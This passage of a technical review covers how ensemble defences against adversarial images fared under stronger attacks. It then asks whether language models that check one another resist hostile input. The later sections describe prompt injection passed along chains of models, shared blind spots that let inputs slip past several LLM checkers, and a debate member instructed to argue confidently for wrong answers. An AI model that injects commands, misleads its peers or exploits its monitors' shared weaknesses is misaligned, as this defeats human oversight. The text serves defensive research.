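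An attacker can't use the gradient of a majority vote, because the number of votes changes in jumps, but can average the members' gradients instead. Ravikumar and colleagues found that one member with a very large gradient often dominates this average, so the attack fools that member and fails against the rest. When they averaged only the signs of the gradients, the attack was up to 1.56 times as successful, with no additional computation. An ensemble can therefore look robust because the attack was poor, much like a single network with masked gradients.

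The guarantees for voting and unanimity cover every possible change to the input, including changes made by an attacker who knows all the members and attacks them together. The gain from averaging linear models also holds against such an attacker, because it is a gain in the combined model's exact margin.

Jonas and Evans certified 85.6% of MNIST test images for an average of ten specialised networks, against 72.7% for a single network trained to be robust on all digits. But ten networks use far more weights and computation than one of the same size, and a larger single network might have gained as much. The theorems of Yang and colleagues and of Deng and Mu don't settle this either, because they compare an ensemble with one of its members or with a single network of the same kind. They show that combining models can help, but not that it works better than training one larger network with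 the same resources.

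## How have ensemble defences fared under strong attacks?

Most ensemble defences train their members to fail in different ways, so that no small change to an input fools all of them. Their designers reported large gains in robust accuracy, but stronger attacks later removed much of this gain. The ensembles that resisted these attacks best were trained on adversarial examples.

### Disagreeing about the wrong classes

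Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to make ensemble members differ without making the ensemble less accurate. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), lets all members agree on the correct class but trains them to divide the remaining probability differently among the wrong classes. If a change to a picture of a cat pushes one member towards "dog" and another towards "truck", neither wrong class gains much in the ensemble's average prediction.

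For each training image, ADP removes the correct class from each member's list of probabilities and rescales the rest of the list to length 1. These lists form the columns of a matrix M, and

diversity = det(MᵀM).

With two members, this equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their lists. It is 0 if two members have identical lists and 1 if all the lists are at right angles. Training minimises the members' cross-entropy losses minus a reward:

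reward = α · (entropy of the average output) + β · log(diversity).

The entropy is higher when the average output spreads its probability more evenly over the classes. Without this term, the best solution would give the correct class all the probability, leaving none for the wrong classes, where the members' outputs could differ. With three members, ten classes and the researchers' α of 2, their equations have a solution in which each member gives 59% to the correct class and 14% to each of three wrong classes that no other member uses. Each wrong class then has only 4.6% in the average output.

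On CIFAR-10, three ResNet-20 networks trained with ADP had a robust accuracy of 30.4% under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.02, compared with 6.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Clean accuracy was 93.4%, slightly higher than without ADP. But the entropy term alone reached 26.8%, so the explicit diversity term added less than four points. (Pang and colleagues point out that the entropy term also makes the members more diverse.)

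The attack was also weak. PGD started from a random point within the budget and took ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel value that started at one edge of the budget could get no further than its original value. Another reason for doubt is that ADP rewards diversity only on unaltered images. Networks can divide their probability differently from one another on those images without moving the decision boundary further away.

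### Different gradients and different weaknesses

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to make the members' gradients point in different directions. They add a gradient alignment loss (GAL) to the members' average cross-entropy:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇J_a, ∇J_b)), summed over all pairs of members a and b,

where ∇J_a is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the image. This is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two gradients. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs, because ordinary ReLUs put so many zeros into the gradients that the penalty is hard to train with.

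The two researchers considered only attackers who don't know the ensemble's weights. Their attacker trains a separate five-member ensemble on the same data, alters images to fool it, and uses those images against the original ensemble. With five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, GAL raised the lowest accuracy across five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. At ε = 0.09, the lowest accuracy with GAL was only 11.7%.

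They also compared GAL with training on adversarial examples made for other, already trained networks. For an architecture with fewer layers, at ε = 0.03, the lowest accuracies were as follows:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 85.1% | 8.8% |
| GAL | 82.4% | 35.0% |
| Other networks' adversarial examples | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| Both | 80.5% | 66.9% |

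Adversarial examples helped about twice as much as diverse gradients, though GAL still added seven points to their effect.

*DVERGE* (2020) uses adversarial examples to make the members of an ensemble diverse. As Deng and Mu describe it, the method takes two training photographs, say a cat and a ship, and alters the ship slightly so that a layer inside one member responds to it much as it does to the cat. Another member then learns to label the altered picture "ship", and so learns not to rely on the patterns that mislead the first. This builds on the work of Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features. In practice each member trains only on pictures made to mislead the others, so DVERGE is a form of adversarial training.

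TRS, the method based on the transfer bounds in the previous section, penalises both similar gradients and large ones.

### Attacks through a substitute network

Ensembles with diverse members should be harder to attack through a substitute network. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested this for ADP and eight other defences. Their strongest attacker had all the training images but not the defence's weights. The attacker used the defence to label the images, trained a substitute on those labels, and made adversarial examples for the substitute.

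On CIFAR-10, ADP did slightly worse against this attacker than a single undefended network, even though its clean accuracy was slightly higher. On Fashion-MNIST it did about the same. Mahmood and colleagues had no adequate explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. The substitute may have learned to imitate the ensemble's combined decision. An attack on it would then target changes that move the members' average output, and such changes can exist even when attacks transfer poorly between individual members.

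They also tested an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, in which each member answers yes-or-no questions and the pattern of answers identifies the class. On CIFAR-10, it beat the undefended network only when the attacker had 1% of the training images.

One ensemble, Buffer Zones, did much better. It applies a different secret transformation to the image for each member and gives no label unless all members agree. With eight members, it increased the share of adversarial examples stopped in one attack on CIFAR-10 by 66.7 percentage points over the undefended network. Withholding labels also deprived the attacker of data for training a substitute model. But clean accuracy fell by 17 points, and the test did not cover an attacker who knows the transformations.

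Mahmood and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues tested ADP against attackers who know everything about it. The study used more attack steps than the original tests and found ADP less robust than its designers had claimed.

### Why standard attacks overestimated ensembles

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) gives two reasons why gradient attacks often fail against ensembles that an attacker could fool. One is that most of these ensembles average their members' probabilities. If every member is nearly certain of the correct class, the probabilities barely change with small changes to the image, so the gradient of their average nearly vanishes.

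The other reason is that diversity training makes members' gradients point in different directions, so they partly cancel in the average and leave the attack without a clear direction. Attacks designed to fool most of the members are also harder than necessary, because an ensemble can be wrong even when most of its members are right. Suppose that three members give the correct class probabilities of 60%, 60% and 10%, and one rival class gets the rest. The average for the correct class is only 43%, so the ensemble is wrong although two of its three members are right. In tests on eight-member ensembles, fooling three members was usually enough if the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two if it averaged logits.

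The MORA attack weights each member by how much the ensemble's lead for the correct class would change if that member's lead changed. Members that the attack has already fooled get a weight of zero. When the ensemble averages probabilities and there are two classes, the weight of any other member is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability for the correct class. So a member at just over 50% gets about 25 times the weight of one at 99%. MORA adds the members' weighted logits together and combines the sum with the ensemble's own output. It divides each of these two terms by its own gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so that large logits can't make the gradient vanish.

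Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual perturbation budget. The earlier figures in the table come from the papers that proposed the defences or from reproductions of their results. All the ensembles average their members' predicted probabilities.

| Defence | Members | Clean | Earlier figure | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
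|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL | 3 | 89.4% | 19.5% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GAL | 8 | 92.5% | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0% | 47.4% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS | 3 | 70.0% | 19.7% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| TRS | 8 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

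ADP has almost no robustness even at this small budget. AutoAttack had already shown this, so much of the earlier overestimate came from testing with weak attacks. MORA made the largest difference for the eight-member GAL ensemble, where it lowered robust accuracy to ten points below AutoAttack's result in fewer than a third as many steps.

The eight-member DVERGE ensemble lost only four points, which is consistent with its members having trained on adversarial images. But its robust accuracy of 55.6% is for changes of at most 0.01 (ε = 0.01). The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 44.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack when the changes can be three times as large. At ε = 0.02, most of the ensemble defences in the study had zero or near-zero robust accuracy.

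Kariyappa and Qureshi had claimed only that GAL resists transfer attacks, so a successful white-box attack does not contradict them. Because no trained TRS networks were available, Yu and colleagues trained their own with the designers' code. Those networks classified only about 70% of unaltered images correctly, so better-trained ones might be more robust.

### Votes and averages under attack

The same study combined each set of members in three ways. The table shows robust accuracy under MORA at ε = 0.01 for two of the eight-member ensembles.

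| Defence | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 60.5% | 55.6% | 46.1% |
| GAL | 30.7% | 27.4% | 20.2% |

Voting did worst, although it has the better guarantee, that the ensemble's margin is at least as large as the median member's. This guarantees little if most members have tiny margins. Unlike voting, averaging logits can let a few members that still score the correct class much higher outweigh several that score a wrong class slightly higher.

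With averaged logits, AutoAttack came within one percentage point of MORA on all twelve ensembles in the study, so averaging probabilities must account for most of AutoAttack's overestimation. Ordinary PGD still left the eight-member GAL ensemble with 53.7% accuracy, compared with 30.7% under MORA, so averaging logits does not make a weak attack adequate.

### Adversarial training for the whole group

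An alternative is to attack the combined output during training and update all the members on the resulting examples. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Strength in Numbers* with wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. They averaged the members' probabilities, attacked that average with seven steps of a PGD-like attack, and trained on equal parts of clean and attacked images.

They also trained a single network 1.5 times as wide as an ensemble member to separate the effects of grouping and size. The table shows accuracy at 8/255.

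| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 95% | 9% | 4% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarial training | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | not reported | not reported | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one | 87% | 52% | 52% |

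The ensemble of two ordinary networks looks more robust than it is when the attack is short. Under 20 steps of PGD, it seems to have four times the robust accuracy of a single network, but after 500 steps its robust accuracy falls almost to zero.

Training the two networks jointly raised robust accuracy to 52%, five points above two networks trained separately. Both pairs used the same architecture, so the gain came from joint training. The jointly trained pair also beat the wider network by five points, with roughly the same size and amount of computation. The comparison slightly favours the wider network, which is 1.5 times as wide as each member and so has about 2.25 times as many weights, while the pair has only twice as many.

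These tests predate AutoAttack, and averaging the members' probabilities can hide gradients from an attacker. To check for this, Grefenstette and colleagues attacked a four-member ensemble through its logits. Its robust accuracy fell from 52% under 20-step PGD to 49.7%, and to 48.7% when they averaged the logits instead. If the two-member ensemble lost as much under the stronger attack and the wider network lost nothing, the ensemble's lead over that network would shrink by about half. Going from two members to four doubled the number of weights but brought no clear gain in robustness.

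The members of the four-network group were much weaker alone than together:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Group | 87.6% | 49.7% |

Joint training only requires the average of the members' outputs to be right, so no member has to classify every image correctly on its own, and the four members behave more like branches of one network than like independent classifiers. The researchers suggest that members may be more confident on the images they handle robustly, and so have more influence on the average for those images, but they did not test this.

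Adding members to an ensemble can reduce its robustness. Yu and colleagues also attacked DVERGE ensembles that had been trained with added adversarial training, using ε = 0.03. As the number of members rose from three to five to eight, clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.1% to 86.7%, while robust accuracy fell from 42.7% to 40.8% to 39.4%. MORA and AutoAttack gave results within 0.1 points of each other on these ensembles, so masking is unlikely to explain the pattern. The pattern resembles the trade-off in TRADES when its robustness term gets less weight.

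### Choosing a member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random each time it classifies an image. This takes only as much computation as a single network, and the attacker can't know which member the ensemble will pick.

Whether picking a member at random helps depends on how many members one change can fool. Suppose three members have margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A change of 0.2 fools only the first member, so a random choice is wrong a third of the time, while a majority vote is still right. If a larger change fools two members, the vote is always wrong, but a random choice is still right a third of the time. However, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one success, and so can exploit the weakest member.

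Randomness also makes testing harder. An attack that follows the members' average gradient may fool none of them, even if a change aimed at one member would succeed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that avoids this problem and concluded that randomised ensembles are more vulnerable than a single network with standard adversarial training.

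### An ensemble inside one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a different kind of ensemble in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024). Their classifier takes several noisy versions of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network. They reported high robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacks on the network also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which seemed to show real robustness.

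A re-evaluation later that year, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attributed the result to gradient masking. The randomness and the way the classifier combined its predictions had made the gradients unreliable. Attacks that accounted for both removed most of the reported robust accuracy. Changes that resemble the target class are therefore not enough to show that the boundary is far away.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

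A group can also combine two networks with different strengths, one accurate but easy to attack and the other robust but less accurate. Suppose the mixture gives the robust network's probabilities a weight of α and the accurate network's a weight of 1 − α. In the worst case, an attacker makes the accurate network certain of a wrong class. The mixture is still right if the robust network's lead for the correct class over that wrong class exceeds

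(1 − α) / α.

With α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67, for example 80% for the top class against 13% for the second. If the robust network is wrong on an unaltered image by less than 0.67, an accurate network that assigns the right answer a probability of 1 can outweigh it. The mixture therefore works well if the robust network's lead is large when it is right, even under attack, and small when it is wrong.

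*MixedNUTS* (2024) transforms the robust network's logits to exaggerate this difference before mixing, and needs no further training of either network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixture has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The leading single network on RobustBench has 1.5 points less clean accuracy (93.68%) and four points more robust accuracy (73.71%). The mixture's clean accuracy is also slightly higher than that of the ordinary network on the leaderboard, which has 0% robust accuracy.

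Mixing therefore recovers clean accuracy with a modest loss of robustness. If the attacker can always fool the accurate network, the mixture's margins are no larger than the robust network's. A better mixture still requires training a better robust network first.

### Certified ensembles

Ensembles can help randomised smoothing because averaging makes the members' scores vary less under noise. Suppose that, over the noisy copies of an image, each member's gap between the correct class and its only rival follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The member classifies a share Φ(m/s) of the copies correctly, so the smoothing formula gives a certified radius of σ·m/s. Averaging several members leaves m unchanged but reduces s. If any two members' gaps have a correlation of ρ, the radius grows by the same factor as the margin of averaged linear models, with ρ in place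 of the cosine. Five members with ρ = 0.5 would have a certified radius 1.29 times that of one member.

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks with different amounts of noise and smooths their combined decision. Each network learns from the softened probabilities of a teacher network instead of plain labels. To combine the outputs, CEAR either gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy or takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs. A few badly wrong members affect this median less than they would an average.

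The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 perturbations. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble that averages its members with fixed weights. The last column shows the best of four versions of CEAR, and the best version differs between rows.

| Radius | σ | One smoothed network | SWEEN | Best CEAR version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 37% | 46% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
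| 1.5 | 1.0 | 6% | 9% | 15% |

At a radius of 0.5, SWEEN improves on the single network by about as much as increasing every radius of that network by a quarter would. In the formula for five members, that increase corresponds to a ρ slightly above 0.5. CEAR gains another five points, but part of that gain may come from choosing the best of four versions after the test.

A stronger single classifier can outperform either ensemble. Sun and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier that uses a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies. With the same values of σ, it certified 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 28.6% at 1.0. CEAR also takes about five times as long to run as a single smoothed network of the kind it uses.

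Sadig and colleagues report that attacks succeeded on 46% of images against one version of CEAR at 0.03 in ℓ∞, compared with 96.6% against the single network. The comparison unfairly favours CEAR, because they attacked the single network directly but attacked CEAR's members one at a time and checked whether the examples transferred to the others. No attack targeted the combined decision, and CEAR adds noise to inputs to obscure the gradients. Its certificates are much better evidence, because they hold regardless of the attack.

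*LOTOS* (2024) found that lowering the Lipschitz constants of an ensemble's members makes each one more robust but also makes adversarial examples transfer more easily between them. This may be a particular problem for ensembles of certified networks with small Lipschitz constants. To reduce the transfer, the paper's method trains corresponding layers of different members to be most sensitive to different directions. This raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points against black-box attacks, which are weaker than an attack on the whole ensemble by someone who knows every member.

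## Do language models that check one another resist adversarial inputs better?

Several language models can check the same input in three ways. Each model can give its own verdict, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines the verdicts. The models can discuss the input before they answer. Or they can form a chain, in which one model reads the input and the next reads the first one's output. Because there is no agreed definition of a margin for text, researchers mostly measure how often an attack succeeds or how much it lowers accuracy.

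### Three checkers that each miss 10%

Suppose three models screen incoming text, each misses 10% of hostile inputs, and the system refuses a text if any of them flags it. A hostile input then gets through only if all three miss it. This happens for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of hostile inputs if their failures are independent, but for 10%, the same as with one model, if they all fail on the same inputs.

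Even a small overlap in the checkers' failures can greatly raise the group's miss rate. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of hostile inputs. If 1% of hostile inputs fool every checker and the other failures are independent, all three miss 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% they would miss if all their failures were independent. Adding more checkers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 1%.

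The rule for combining verdicts also matters. If three independent checkers each miss 10% of hostile inputs, a majority vote misses 2.8%, because an input gets through when two checkers fail. But if each checker wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts, a majority vote refuses only 0.7% of them, while a rule that refuses any text flagged by at least one checker refuses 14.3%. A majority vote can also do worse than its best member. If one checker misses 1% of hostile inputs and the other two miss 20% each, the vote misses 4.3%, even if their failures are independent.

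All these figures are averages over a fixed collection of hostile inputs. An attacker who optimises against the group looks for inputs that every checker misses, so a shared weakness on even 1% of inputs may be enough. The average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of resistance to such an attacker, just as a test with random noise is a poor measure of an image's margin.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

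Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

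Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for these similarities. According to their regression, two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time.

This measure covers only inputs that both models get wrong. A checker labels each input either hostile or harmless, so two checkers that are both wrong about an input always agree. The relevant measure for checkers is how often both get the same input wrong.

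Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that captures this overlap better. Their CAPA score (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The observed agreement takes into account the probability that each model gives to each answer. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means perfect agreement.

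For example, suppose two checkers each judge 90% of hostile inputs correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the inputs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If κ is 0.5 instead of 0, they agree on 91% and are both wrong on 5.5%. That means 5.5 times as many hostile inputs get past both checkers, although each is as accurate as before.

Goel and colleagues computed the score for 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Average similarity rose with accuracy, more strongly among models trained to follow instructions. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

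Both studies found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. But the studies used ordinary exam questions and models available by mid-2025, so they don't show how often the same adversarial input fools two current models.

### Combining verdicts on harmful text

In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a group of five detectors for hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The detectors are BERT and four related language models, which classify text rather than write it. The attacker rewords a harmful post, keeping its meaning, so that a detector classifies it as harmless.

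The system has a larger language model rewrite the incoming post several times without changing its meaning. The detectors then score the original and all the rewrites, and the system averages the scores. If an attack depends on particular wording, most of the rewrites should undo it. On a dataset of rumours, the most successful of four attacks fooled BERT alone 74.95% of the time. Most of the improvement came from rewriting, which reduced this to 31.91%. Using all five detectors reduced it further, to 19.68%.

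The complete system also uses adversarial training and learns how much weight to give each score. An attack not used in training succeeded 23.05% of the time against the best single detector, compared with 13.16% against the full group. However, all the systems in this comparison appear to have faced the same altered texts, and an attack fitted to the whole group might have succeeded more often.

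Chai and colleagues' mathematical argument for adding detectors is also optimistic because it assumes that the detectors' scores are uncorrelated. Correlation reduces the gain from averaging, as it does for image classifiers. Chai and colleagues cite evidence that text classifiers share weaknesses. In work by Jin and colleagues, texts altered to fool a convolutional network also fooled a recurrent network 84.9% of the time and BERT 90.2% of the time.

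Chai and colleagues warn that if developers adversarially train only the detectors, the weighting may favour the less robust ones. They therefore train the weighting on attacked texts too, alternating between training it and training the detectors, with separate data for each. The table shows how often the unseen attack succeeded against different versions of the system.

| Version | Attack success |
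|---|---|
| Adversarial training of detectors and weighting | 13.16% |
| Adversarial training of detectors only | 13.89% |
| Fixed weights | 14.80% |
| Most confident detector decides | 16.48% |
| No adversarial training | 16.80% |

Relying on the most confident detector works poorly because an altered text can make a detector give a wrong answer with high confidence. Hardening the weighting as well as the detectors gained only 0.7 points. None of the four attacks targeted the weighting, so the results don't show how well it would resist one that did. An attacker who could shift most of the weight to one detector would have to fool only that detector.

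The layers of a single model can also act as a committee. AEGIS, described in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), looks for instructions hidden in outside text by examining several of a language model's layers. Each layer votes, and the system flags the text if enough layers agree. If each layer wrongly flags at most 10% of harmless texts, then by the paper's bound a majority vote of n layers wrongly flags at most e^(−0.32n) of them, or about 4% for ten layers.

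The bound assumes that the layers' errors are nearly independent, which is doubtful because each layer works on the output of the one before. It also covers only false alarms, not how often a hostile input gets through because too few layers recognise it.

### Discussion before the answer

Discussion helps if models that are right correct models that are wrong more often than they are misled by them. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a false text has misled one of three models, while the other two are right. A majority vote already gives the right answer, so discussion can only preserve that answer or change it to the wrong one. If the text has misled two models, the vote gives the wrong answer and discussion can only help.

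Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave some members of a three-model group a false passage relevant to the question, but did not instruct any member to deceive the others. They compared a debate of up to five turns with a majority vote among three separate answers, with the same number of misled members in both. They tested three open-weight models on commonsense reasoning, factual questions and moral judgements.

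When one of the three members was misled, debate was never significantly better than a vote without debate. On moral judgements, debate that ended in a vote was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than a vote alone for all three models. Without debate, the two unaffected members would have outvoted the misled one, but in a debate they sometimes adopted its answer.

There were 0.17 to 0.53 switches per debate to the misled member's answer, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 to an unaffected member's. The misled member disagreed with the others far more often, so it had more chances to change their answers. When they disagreed, unaffected members switched to its answer no more often than to any other dissenting member's.

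With two or three misled members, debate beat a vote without debate by up to 24 points when the debate ended in a vote, and by up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted. The case of three misled members is closest to an adversarial input that the whole group reads, so this is some evidence that discussion can help against one. However, debates between copies of Llama-3.3 still did worse than the vote on commonsense reasoning, and nobody had optimised the passages against the debate. Under voting, a one-sentence warning that the extra text might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points, with no significant loss when the text was true.

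In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested groups with a hostile member, instructed to argue confidently for a wrong answer. Their main experiment used difficult mathematics problems and three copies of Llama-3.1-70B. They replaced one copy with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, in either an honest or a hostile role. The table shows how often the honest members changed their answers after the first exchange and how accurate they were at the end of the debate.

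| Group | Changed to a wrong answer | Changed to the right answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama | 11.0% | 1.3% | 42% |
| Two copies and an honest different model | 14.8% | 27.3% | 71% |
| Two copies and a hostile different model | 39.8% | 4.4% | 22% |

The honest members changed their answers more than three times as often when the hostile member was present, and their final accuracy was about half as high. Nilayam and colleagues instead emphasise the share of changes that end in a wrong answer, which is 89% in the first group, 35% in the second and 90% in the third. By this measure, the group with the hostile member is hardly worse than three copies of Llama.

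Their advice on adding a different model also depends on the measure. Measured by the share of harmful changes, adding one helps unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds about 98%. For final accuracy, the same calculation gives a limit of about 59%.

In another experiment, the group contained two honest copies of Llama and a hostile one. When both honest members first answered a problem correctly, at least one of them ended with a wrong answer 30.8% of the time. Replacing one honest copy with gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6.1%. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that a different honest model protects a group against a hostile member. However, gpt-oss-120b's own answers count towards the 6.1%. If it is better at mathematics than Llama, some of the improvement comes from those answers and not from protecting Llama.

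Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up correct answers in response to another model's reasoning. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that a debate's success depends on whether members can overturn a wrong consensus.

### Chains of models

A chain of language models is vulnerable because each model receives instructions and outside material as one stream of text. Chen and colleagues describe attacks in which someone places a command in a web page or email that a model later reads. If the model treats the command as an instruction, the attacker can influence what it does. The command may then reach the next model through the first one's output, so the second model can be at risk even if it never sees the original page or email.

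Whether a longer chain of models is safer depends on what the added models do. Suppose four models each read different outside material, and each has a 5% chance of following a hostile command in it. If one failure is enough to compromise the result and the failures are independent, the chance of a compromise is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, and each additional model that reads outside material raises it. But if there are two models, and the second only checks the first one's output and can stop it, a compromise requires both to fail. If each has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of a compromise is 5% × 5% = 0.25%.

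A chain of language models that check one another can resist attacks better than its most resistant member, but only if the checker can reject bad output and fails on different inputs from the models it checks. The checker also needs enough information to detect the problem. A summary may leave out the evidence of an attack, but giving the checker the original text can expose it to the same attack.

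Studies of language models as judges suggest that the judges often miss mistakes they would make themselves. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias with nine judges and free-text answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Choosing a checker from a different company may therefore help, but models from different companies also share mistakes.

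A checker can also accept a claim despite having the knowledge needed to reject it. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trivedi in which language models reviewed an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps in a digital forensics case. The interpretation relied on an unsupported claim about Windows 10. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, although they had the knowledge needed to reject it.
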